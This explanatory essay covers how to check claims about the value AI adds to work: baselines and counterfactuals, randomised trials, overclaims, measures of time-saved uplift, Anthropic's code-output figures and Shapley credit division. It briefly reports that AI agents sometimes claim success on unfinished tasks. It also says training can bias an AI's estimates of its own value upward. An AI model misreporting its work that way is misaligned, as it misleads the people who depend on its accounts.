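# Claims about the value AI adds to work, and how to check them

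## What a claim of AI value says

A value claim is a statement that an AI system produced some amount of benefit in time, output or money. For example, a software company tells customers that its assistant saves each employee five hours a week, a manager tells the board that AI has cut a department's costs, or an employee tells the manager that a report took half as long as usual. Firms rely partly on such claims when they buy software, plan staffing and brief investors. The claims are hard to check because the person and the AI usually work on the same thing, so it is not obvious from the finished result how much each contributed.

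An invented case helps. An analyst at a consulting firm writes a market report for a client. Suppose that somebody could know, as nobody in a real firm could, what the report would be worth under four arrangements:

| Who does the work | Worth of the report |
|--|--|
| Analyst alone | 60 |
| AI alone | 20 |
| Analyst and AI together | 100 |
| Analyst with a rival tool | 90 |

The unit is arbitrary; hundreds of dollars will do.

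### Four different claims

The analyst actually works with the AI, and the report is worth 100. The vendor, or the AI itself if asked, might claim that the AI did the work, that the work succeeded, that the result would not have happened without the AI, or that the difference was worth a stated sum. A sales page can make all four claims in one sentence, but each one after the first needs evidence beyond what the previous one needs.

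The claim that the AI did the work is about who did what. Session logs and saved drafts can settle it. They might show that the AI produced three quarters of the text and all of the charts, but they would not show whether the charts are right. Sellers get even the AI's role wrong. *AI Washing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, describes regulators and private plaintiffs challenging claims that overstate the role, sophistication or capabilities of AI in a product.

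To claim that the work succeeded is to make a claim about the report, which someone has to check against a standard, for example by tracing the figures back to their sources or waiting to see whether the client accepts it. A message from the AI that the job is done is not enough, since AI agents sometimes report success on tasks they have left unfinished. The 100 is evidence of success, but it is the value of what the analyst and the AI produced together. Crediting the AI with all of it assumes that the analyst would have handed in nothing without the AI.

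The claim that the result would not have occurred without the AI depends on something nobody saw, the report the analyst would have written without it. What would have happened without the AI, all else being equal, is usually called the counterfactual. Here it is a report worth 60, so the AI added 40 of the 100. The logs are a poor guide to that number. The AI may have written three quarters of the text but added little, because the analyst would have written much the same. It may also have written none of the text but added the whole 40 by catching an error in the analyst's spreadsheet.

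To claim that the difference was worth a stated sum, you also need prices. The example skips this step because its numbers are already sums of money. In real work the difference comes as hours saved, extra pages or fewer mistakes. Someone has to decide what those are worth to the firm, then subtract the licence fee and the cost of the time the analyst spends checking the AI's output. With a licence fee of 15 per report, and ignoring the checking, the gain of 40 falls to 25.

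Evaluators of public policy have long used similar divisions. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, distinguishes process evaluation (how people delivered a programme), impact evaluation (what difference it made) and value-for-money evaluation (whether it was a good use of resources). It warns that impact evidence alone cannot show whether the outcomes justified the cost. It also separates evaluation from "benefits management", the routine tracking of whether expected gains occur, which does not establish what caused them. A firm that tracks rising output on a dashboard after adopting AI is doing benefits management, and may not know how much of the rise, if any, is due to the AI.

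### The baseline

The 40 depends on a choice that value claims often leave out. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Take a unit u, here one analyst with one report. Write Y(u, t) for the outcome under the treatment t and Y(u, c) for the outcome under the control c. The causal effect of t on u is

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

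and it has no value until someone says what c is. The baseline is that c: the alternative with which one compares the AI-assisted result. Against no AI, the AI's contribution is 100 − 60 = 40. Against the rival tool it is 100 − 90 = 10.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. The 40 matters to a firm that has no AI and is deciding whether to start using it. The 10 matters to a firm that already has the rival tool. If the rival costs that firm nothing extra and the new licence costs 15 per report, switching loses 5 per report. Percentages add to the confusion. The AI raised the report's worth by 67% compared with using no AI (40 on top of 60), or by 11% compared with using the rival (10 on top of 90), and it accounts for 40% of the finished report's worth. A vendor could truthfully print any of these, and would probably choose the 67%.

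The baseline also determines what counts as proof. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, wants sellers of AI products to ask themselves, among other things, whether they are promising that the product does something better than a non-AI product. That promise sets a non-AI baseline, so a test in which the product beats a rival AI would not support it.

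The 20 that the AI can produce alone is closest to what a benchmark measures, since a benchmark scores a model's output on a fixed set of tasks with no human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a high benchmark score does not imply better work by the model's users. But in this example, someone who knew only the 20 would underestimate what the AI adds, because the analyst and the AI achieve more together than the sum of their separate results, 80. Dividing the 100 between them is a further problem. One rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over the possible orders of joining.

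"Baseline" is also commonly used in a second sense. In the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, establishing a baseline means collecting information about the situation before the AI arrives. That information is useful but easily confused with the counterfactual. Suppose the analyst's reports were worth 50 last year, before the firm bought the AI, and are worth 100 now. After another year of practice, the analyst would now produce reports worth 60 unaided, so 10 of the 50 increase comes from experience. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates before-and-after comparisons as weak estimates of the counterfactual because other things may have changed in between. The problem is harder when the AI makes a new activity possible. If the firm would never have commissioned the report without the AI, last year's figures contain nothing to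 compare it with, and the counterfactual is whatever the analyst would have done with the day instead.

A good value claim therefore has several parts, and few advertisements include them all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that covers the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the period. It adds that any broader claim needs more evidence. For the analyst's firm, the claim might be "For market reports by our analysts, access to this AI raised the worth of a report by about 40, give or take 10, compared with no AI, between March and June."

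### Why a randomised trial answers a counterfactual question

Nobody can observe the result of the same piece of work both with and without the AI. Once the analyst has written the report with the AI, the report they would have written without it does not exist. Asking them to write it again without the AI will not produce it, because they now know the answers. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His statistical solution estimates the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case.

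A randomised trial assigns AI use by chance, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the AI. For example, a trial might toss a coin for each of 200 analysts, give the AI to those who get heads, and compare the average worth of the two groups' reports. If the analysts chose for themselves, the comparison could mislead. Suppose the AI adds 40 to the worth of anyone's report, and the half who choose it are the stronger analysts, whose unaided reports would be worth 70, while the other half's would be worth 50. The users then average 110 and the non-users 50, a gap of 60, of which 20 comes from the users being stronger analysts. In a large enough trial, a coin toss puts about as many strong analysts in each group, so both groups would average about 60 without the AI. The average of the group without the AI can therefore stand in for the other group's counterfactual, and the observed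 gap of 100 − 60 = 40 estimates the AI's effect.

AI suits this method rather well because it is software, so an employer can control who has access and when. Where withholding the tool is awkward, the UK government suggests randomising when people get it, or who is encouraged and trained to use it.

The answer is still narrower than it may look. An average gain of 40 could come from a gain of 80 for novices and none for experts, in which case no analyst gains 40. If a quarter of the analysts never open the tool, the trial will show a gain of about 30, which is the effect of offering the AI, not of using it. If people in the comparison group quietly use their own chatbot, the measured gain also shrinks. And a trial against no AI cannot produce the figure of 10, because that would require some analysts to work with the rival tool.

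### Overclaims and underclaims

A value overclaim is a value claim larger than the evidence supports, and its size is the gap between the two. If a trial supports a gain of 40 and the vendor advertises 70, the overclaim is 30. If the vendor advertises the full 100 because the AI wrote the report and the client was happy, the overclaim is 60. The vendor has then treated evidence that the work succeeded as evidence of how much difference the AI made. If nobody has made a comparison, the evidence supports no figure, so even a true claim of 40 is an overclaim.

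American advertising law treats that last case in much the same way. The FTC (1984), in its policy statement on advertising substantiation, requires a firm to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, and to have the tests if it advertises that "tests prove" the claim. Later proof that the claim was true does not absolve the firm, though the agency may well decide not to bring a case. Making a false claim is a separate charge. How much evidence the firm needs depends, among other things, on the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of gathering the evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

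An overclaim need not be a lie, which requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. A vendor who sincerely believes the figure of 70 overclaims by as much as one who made it up. One can therefore measure the gap without knowing what the vendor believes, and use the same term for AI systems, for which talk of belief and intent is contested.

Hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent but invented content, is also different from a claim about the AI's value. If the AI puts a non-existent survey into the market report, the report is worse, but nobody has yet made a claim about what the AI contributed. A report with no invented facts can still come with an inflated account of the AI's contribution. If someone asks an AI how many hours it saved and it makes up a number, the answer is both a hallucination and a claim about the AI's value.

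An honest estimate can later prove wrong. Suppose a careful trial finds 40, the firm publishes that figure with its margin of error, and a larger trial the next year finds 25. The first figure was not an overclaim when the firm published it, because it matched the evidence at the time, but it becomes one if the firm keeps using it after the larger trial.

A value claim that is smaller than the evidence supports is an underclaim, and a checker who looks only for exaggeration will miss it. For example, an analyst might tell a manager that the AI "only fixed the formatting" when it raised the report from 60 to 100. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that overestimating AI's capabilities leads to hasty deployment and misplaced reliance, while underestimating them leads to complacency, too little spending on safety and missed uses.

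### Who makes the claims

Most value claims come from a worker, a firm, a vendor or an AI system, and none of them can observe how the work would have turned out without AI.

The worker is closest to the task. The analyst knows which of the AI's suggestions went into the report, which ones were useless and how long the corrections took. But the analyst can only guess what the report would have been like without the AI, and workers' sense of their own speed can differ from their measured speed. Incentives can also bias workers' accounts in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of trial participants who overreport their satisfaction with AI tools to seem tech-savvy, or underreport their use for fear of looking dependent. An analyst who worries about being made redundant has a further reason to understate the AI's part.

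A firm sees less of any one report, but it sees output, costs and revenue across many analysts, before and after it buys the software. It is also best placed to run a trial, since it decides who gets the software, but often it has only the before-and-after figures. It has strong reasons to overstate the value of AI. Debevoise notes that AI claims can raise a company's valuation, attract customers and set it apart when it is up for sale. The manager who chose the tool also wants it to have been a good choice. But a consulting firm that bills by the hour may prefer that its clients not know how much faster the work now goes.

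The vendor has usage data from thousands of customers and can count sessions, documents and accepted suggestions. This is good evidence that people use the product. The data might also show a correlation between heavy use and higher output, but the heavy users may simply be busier or more capable. The vendor rarely learns what became of the report or what the customer would have used instead. It also profits more directly than anyone else from a high figure, so it would rather use the 60 as its baseline than the 90.

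An AI system has a record of the instructions it was given, the files it opened and the results of the commands it ran. It usually has no record of the analyst's later edits, the client's reaction or the analyst's normal working speed, and it can only infer that speed from what it has learned about people in general. Its estimates may also be biased, even though it has no bonus or job at stake. Developers train such systems partly on ratings of their answers, and if the raters like good news, training can push the system's estimates upwards, much as a stake in the sale would.

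## Time saved and value created

Claims about the value AI adds to work are usually stated as time saved, because hours are easier to count than value. A worker who completes a five-hour task in one hour reports a fivefold gain. But the value of that person's working week may rise by far less, because people with a faster tool also change what they spend their time on.

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, described the problem in a May 2026 note, and *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) provided the mathematics. Both use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI raises productivity, and both measure it in three ways.

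### Three measures of uplift

Take a worker with a fixed number of hours and several kinds of task. Write t₀ for the hours a task takes without AI and t₁ for the hours it takes with AI, where AI makes no task slower. Write x₀ for the number of each task the worker does before AI and x₁ for the number afterwards. The function u gives the value of a set of tasks, such as the profit it earns. Adding up over all the tasks:

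uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Uplift on old tasks is how many times as fast the worker could get through the pre-AI workload with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times as long today's workload would take without AI. "New tasks" means everything the worker does now, including any work that involves no AI. A ratio of 1.33 is an uplift of 33%.

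In METR's example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps the same schedule, so daily output goes from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests.

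The old workload took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new workload takes 8 hours and would take 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. Uplift in value depends on what the documents and pull requests are worth together. METR assumes that their value is the square root of their product, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The day's value then rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, an increase of about 41%.

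The three figures are close because the speed-up is small. Suppose instead that a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the value function stays the same. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 documents and 4 pull requests.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|--|--|--|
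| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the fivefold case, the engineer could truthfully report that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but the work is worth a little over twice as much as before.

### Why value lies between the other two

The lower limit comes from the old workload. With AI, the engineer in the first example could finish it in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, for a total of 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That day would be worth 33% more than the old one. The engineer instead chose four documents and eight pull requests. Someone who picks the best available option does at least as well as with any other, so value has risen by at least 33%.

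For the upper limit, imagine taking the AI away again. The new workload would need 12 hours and the engineer has 8, which is enough for two thirds of it: 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That smaller day is worth two thirds of the new day. The engineer could have worked like this before AI and preferred four of each. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, and the new day is worth at most one and a half times the old. Put the general sums in place of 8/6 and 12/8, and the same two steps prove that

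uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR traces the inequalities to 1924 work by the economist A. A. Konüs on the cost of living. Hours here correspond to prices, and the two workloads to shopping baskets.

The proof assumes that the worker allocates time to maximise some objective and has accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. It also assumes that the value function is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling every task doubles the value (u(ax) = a·u(x) for any positive a). This assumption fails if, for example, the firm has no use for a second batch of documents. If value only ranks outcomes from worse to better, the ratio u(x₁)/u(x₀) has no meaning, but the gain can still be defined as how many times as many hours the worker would have needed, at pre-AI speeds, to do equally well. When the value function is homogeneous of degree one, this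 definition gives the same number as the ratio.

Real workers don't meet these assumptions, and METR accepts that the order can then reverse. People divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, which may be wrong. They may also use AI on a task where it currently makes them less productive because they expect to get better at it. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves to seven hours of pull requests and one hour of documents. The day now yields seven pull requests and two documents. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, uplift on new tasks is about 13% (a factor of 9/8), and value has fallen from 4 to √14, or about 3.74. A firm that timed the old tasks would report a gain of a third even though the value of the engineer's work fell.

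### Cadillac tasks

The overstatement is worst when AI makes a very time-consuming task quick. An earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compared this to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A driver who has always bought Toyotas may now buy the Cadillac, but gains less than the old difference in price. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI made it quick.

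A demand curve makes the size of the error visible. Plot the hours a task costs on the vertical axis, and on the horizontal axis the number of times a person would do it at each cost. As the cost falls, the person does the task more often. Each extra task is worth roughly the cost at which the person starts to bother with it, so the gain on that task is that cost minus what it costs now. Adding up these gains gives the area under the demand curve between the old cost and the new one. Cunningham and Whitfill measure value in hours of leisure here, and place the area between two rectangles:

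(t₀ − t₁)·x₀ ≤ ∫ x(t) dt ≤ (t₀ − t₁)·x₁

where the integral runs from t₁ to t₀. The rectangle on the left counts the hours saved only on tasks the person did already. The one on the right credits the full saving to every task the person does now.

Suppose someone would build a small app for their own use only if it took two hours or less. Without AI, an app takes 200 hours, so they build none. With AI, it takes one hour, and they build ten. The right-hand rectangle gives 10 × 199 = 1,990 hours saved, but the real gain is at most one hour per app, or ten hours in all. If an app took 2,000 hours without AI, the calculated saving would rise to 19,990 hours, while the real gain would still be at most ten. The demand curve is L-shaped, and its vertical part can be any height, so the overstatement has no upper limit.

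The app builder example resembles a real case. One of the paper's two authors began making personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app on the first attempt. Earlier, smaller reductions in effort had not persuaded him to start. Doing months of work in minutes felt like a huge gain, but he had done almost no such programming before, and the authors take this as evidence that it was worth little to him relative to the effort it required.

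If someone would not have spent 200 hours on an app, that sets only an upper limit on its value, which could be 150 hours or two. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 post about its own use of AI, describes work whose value is similarly uncertain. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise. If the company had been allocating its engineers sensibly, the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time, though they may still have been worth a great deal.

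Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while national productivity grows modestly. Some of the saved time may also never turn into output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) points out that workers can take it as leisure on the job, doing the same work with less effort. This benefits the worker but won't appear in the employer's output figures or the national accounts.

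### Hulten's theorem

Economists who want one figure for a whole job or a whole country seldom have a demand curve for every task. Many use a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by about the size of that improvement multiplied by that part's share of the total. An industry whose sales equal 3% of GDP and which becomes 10% more productive adds about 0.3% to GDP. If the supply of labour and capital stays the same, the formula is

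ΔY/Y ≈ Σ λₖ · ΔAₖ/Aₖ

where Y is real GDP, Aₖ is the productivity of producer k and λₖ is that producer's sales divided by GDP.

The theorem holds for perfectly competitive economies. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) stress in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that it holds only to a first approximation, and they extend it to larger changes, where it matters how easily one input can replace another. An article on their work in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares electricity production with Walmart. Each has US sales equal to roughly 3% of GDP, yet a failure of the electricity supply would surely do more damage than a failure of Walmart.

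For one worker, sales shares become time shares. If a fraction s of pre-AI time went on tasks that AI speeds up by a factor β, the version of the rule for large changes is

ln(y₁/y₀) = s · ln β

with y₀ and y₁ for total output before and after. Cunningham and Whitfill show that taking logarithms in this way assumes unit-elastic demand: when a task's time cost falls by 1%, the worker does 1% more of it, so the hours spent on it never change. The engineer in the first example behaves exactly like this. With s = 0.5 and β = 2, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35, which is a gain of 41%.

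Few people can be sure that their own tasks behave so neatly. Cunningham worked out how much this matters, using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one kind of work stands in for another:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.1× speed-up on half of pre-AI time | 5× speed-up on a tenth of pre-AI time | 5× speed-up on a tenth of time with AI |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 (tasks needed in fixed proportions) | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40% |
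| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 (the assumption in the log formula) | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 40% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10% | 400% | impossible |

For a 10% speed-up, the elasticity hardly matters unless the tasks are close to perfect substitutes. For a fivefold speed-up, the kind AI vendors like to talk about, the estimated gain ranges from under 9% to 400%, depending on the elasticity. The estimate also depends on whether the time shares were recorded before or after AI arrived. Cunningham illustrates this with a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by its spending before the machine, a household that bought no gold seems to gain nothing. Judged by its spending afterwards, when 1% of its income goes on gold taps and spoons, its income seems to have doubled, because those things would have cost a year's pay at the old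 price.

Mixing the two kinds of data introduces another error. METR finds one in an Anthropic estimate that Claude raises aggregate productivity by about 17%, which applied an 80% time saving on each task to 11% of work. The 11% describes whole categories of pre-AI work, while the 80% comes from the requests people now send to Claude, which are probably the ones where it helps most. A translator may get one paragraph done five times faster without the rest of the job speeding up. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* finds that a single task accounts for about 70% of the time saved by the average user in its data, which is a reason to take this problem seriously.

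Other people can also lose time when AI speeds up a task. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which errors missed in review come back as rework. In this model, the average task can get faster while waiting times across the workflow rise sharply. An estimate that multiplies the number of affected tasks by their mean saving can therefore overstate what the organisation gains.

### Eight times as much code

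Counting output avoids having to guess how long tasks would have taken without AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being merged. The post is slightly inconsistent about the baseline, which it elsewhere gives as 2021–2025, although output was flat until the end of 2024 and climbed during 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

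The figure is not an uplift in any of METR's three senses. It is x₁/x₀ for one kind of task, with no information about the other tasks or about what the code is worth. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to get from this number to a researcher's total output. He used a standard economic model known as Cobb–Douglas:

Y = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Y is research output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so "everything else" stays constant. If code output rises by a factor of M, research output rises by a factor of M^β. He sets β at one half, roughly the middle of the answers he got from people he asked. With eight times as much code, research output therefore rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. The engineer example used the same square root, but with twice as much code.

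The obvious worry is substitutability, which made such a difference in Cunningham's table. Here it makes almost none:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

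If code is of little use without other work, researchers will shift their time to that other work as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires an enormous speed-up, which frees most of the day for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a speed-up of four or five is enough, but each extra line is worth more than in the first case. These differences nearly cancel, so the total gain is similar in both cases. If code cannot replace other work at all (an elasticity of substitution of zero), an eightfold rise is impossible, because other work would limit code output to at most twice its old level. Anthropic reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is a bottleneck of this kind, but evidently not a complete one.

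Part of the robustness is luck. Near an elasticity σ of 1, the effect of substitutability on the uplift U is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.39, and 8 happens to be close to that. If the figure were 4.4 instead of 8, the same equations would give a range of about 1.97 to 2.23, rather than 2.75 to 2.91, as the elasticity varied between 2 and 0.5.

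The answer is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half, though he says he is quite unsure of it. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, β would be one third and the answer would be 8^(1/3), or 2.

### What could bring the figure below two

Kwa himself worries mostly about M, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' completed pull requests had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI, though the figures come from only ten developers and much older models. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which cuts the eightfold rise to about 4.4. He also allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. That allowance alone lowers the uplift from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adding the verbosity correction lowers it to between 1.84 and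 2.08. But he notes that code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so greater verbosity probably explains little of the later rise.

Some AI-written code works but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. These Cadillac tasks all add to the line count. Kwa argues that such code still has a minimum value. If AI speeds it up less than 25-fold, a rational researcher would write it only if it was worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour of unaided work, as the code they would otherwise write by hand.

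The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to maximise research progress, but a researcher who writes code because it has become fun may not. Kwa calls this assumption "somewhat dubious" and notes that developers in the METR trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researcher output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. If AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the simple model gives 3.22 times. Others at METR disagree. In a comment Kwa prints, Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the true increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, and the square root of 2.5 is about 1.6.

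Rush's argument seems stronger. Kwa assumes that only very large effects could bring the result below 2, but the corrections multiply, so two moderate ones are enough. The line count shows that Anthropic's researchers get more done with AI, but determining whether they get 1.6 or 2.8 times as much done would require Anthropic's internal records of what the code was for.

### Researcher output and the pace of progress

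Anthropic's own statement sounds more modest. Its June 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the effect of AI assistance "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of the company's AI progress. Anthropic bases this on internal measures, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

Kwa estimates how much more a researcher produces, while Anthropic describes how fast its AI improves, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for the earlier Mythos Preview that surveyed staff estimated a productivity uplift of around fourfold, and that this implied less than a doubling of progress.

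Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of AI research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, Kwa's labour speed-up of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling progress would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Greenblatt also thinks that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. On that view, doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3. So researchers could be producing well over twice as much while Anthropic's statement remained true.

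The size of the gap between the two quantities is disputed. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling progress would need an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or something like 40-fold. Greenblatt finds that very hard to believe if "uplift" means that everyone works that many times faster at everything. He suspects the survey captured something vaguer. A company could report how many times faster its staff would have to work without AI to be equally useful, which is close to an uplift in value. It could also report how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is an uplift on new tasks and will be higher wherever Cadillac tasks are common. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for uplift in the stricter sense was about 1.55 in April, before most of the quarter that Kwa analysed.

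The word "AI-attributable" also excludes a good deal. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff credited it with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up only the positive claims.

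As of August 2026, the company still held that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to its risk report as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

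## Dividing credit for a joint result

When a person specifies an approach and an AI carries it out, as in some of the Mythos Preview cases, one can ask what difference the AI made to the result or what share of the result is the AI's. The questions sound alike, and people often answer one with a figure for the other, but only shares have to add up to the whole result.

The analyst from the first section produces a market report worth 60 without the AI and 100 with it. The AI alone could produce a report worth 20. A contributor's marginal contribution is the amount by which the value of the result falls when that contributor leaves and the rest stay. Without the AI, the value falls from 100 to 60, so the AI's marginal contribution is 40, as before. Without the analyst, it falls from 100 to 20, so the analyst's marginal contribution is 80. The two contributions add up to 120, which is 20 more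 than the report is worth.

The excess comes from double counting. Working separately, the two would produce 60 + 20 = 80, so 20 of the 100 exists only because they worked together. That 20 would be lost if either left, so both marginal contributions include all of it. The vendor who claims 40 and the analyst who claims 80 are both right about the difference they made, but a firm with 100 to hand out cannot pay both claims in full.

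When the analyst and the AI are substitutes, their marginal contributions add up to less than the joint result is worth. Suppose each could produce a report worth 60 alone, but one worth only 80 together, because they mostly find the same things. Removing either would lower the report's value by 20, so their marginal contributions add up to 40, and the other 40 is credited to neither. If they found exactly the same things, each would have a marginal contribution of zero to a joint report worth 60.

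### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division that always adds up. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the result rises when they join. Then average over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Analyst adds | AI adds |
|--|--|--|
| Analyst, then AI | 60 | 40 |
| AI, then analyst | 80 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 70 | 30 |

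The shares add up to 100 because each row does. With two contributors, the shares can be calculated more quickly by adding half of the extra 20 they produce together to what each would produce alone, which gives 60 + 10 = 70 and 20 + 10 = 30. In the substitutes case, each adds 60 when joining first and 20 when joining second, so each gets the average, 40.

For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

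φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the value that a group S produces, |S| is the number of its members, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty one. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to that group. The first is the probability that exactly that group has already joined when i arrives, if all orders are equally likely.

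A firm deciding whether to buy an AI licence needs to know how much value the AI adds, not its share of the credit. If the licence costs 35 per report and the AI adds 40, a firm that goes by the AI's share of 30 will cancel the licence and lose 5 per report. In the substitutes case, with a licence at 30, a firm that goes by the AI's share of 40 will keep paying for something that adds only 20. Shares are useful for dividing a fixed sum, such as a fee that two suppliers earned jointly.

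### Which axioms are about fairness

Papers on teams of AI agents often call the Shapley value the fair division, because it is the only rule that satisfies a few plausible conditions, or axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group produces.
- Symmetry: contributors who play the same part get the same share, whatever their names.
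- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: the shares for two projects taken together equal the sum of the shares for each.

Neyman also shows that the same rule follows when a different condition replaces additivity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* uses only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers null players. Shapley's own proof applied only to superadditive games, in which two groups never produce less together than they would separately. The substitutes example fails that condition, since 80 is less than 60 + 60, but *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* extends the proof to all games.

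The mathematics is sound, but most of the axioms are not about causes. The efficiency axiom, for example, is an accounting rule that requires the shares of credit to add up to 100%. Causal contributions don't have to add up that way. If a report is worthless unless it has both an analyst and a client database, each makes a difference equal to the report's full value, so the two differences add up to 200%.

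The symmetry axiom determines how the joint 20 is divided. A firm might object that the analyst was there first and the AI is the addition, so only the top row of the table matters, which gives 60 to the analyst and 40 to the AI. That division violates symmetry but satisfies the other three axioms. Whether being there first should count is a question of fairness or bargaining power, which no experiment could answer.

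Additivity also rules out dividing credit in proportion to what each would produce alone, which would give the analyst 75 and the AI 25. Suppose there is a second report on which each would produce 20 alone and 40 together. If the firm divides credit for each report separately, the analyst gets 75 + 20 = 95. If it treats the two reports as one project, the analyst gets two thirds of 140, or about 93. The analyst's Shapley value is 90 either way. This consistency is convenient for bookkeeping, but the analyst and the AI did the same work however the firm groups the reports.

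The null player axiom comes closest to a causal claim, but its converse fails. When the analyst and the AI find exactly the same things, each gets a Shapley value of 30, although the firm would lose nothing if it dropped only one of them.

### Groups that never worked alone

The calculation also needs numbers that firms rarely have. A randomised trial of the AI would measure the value of the analyst's work without the AI (60) and with it (100), but not the value of the AI's work alone (20), because nobody in the trial would leave the AI to write reports by itself. If that last value is x, the AI's share is (40 + x)/2, which is 20 if x is 0 and 50 if the AI could match the analyst's 60. The AI's marginal contribution is 40 whatever x is.

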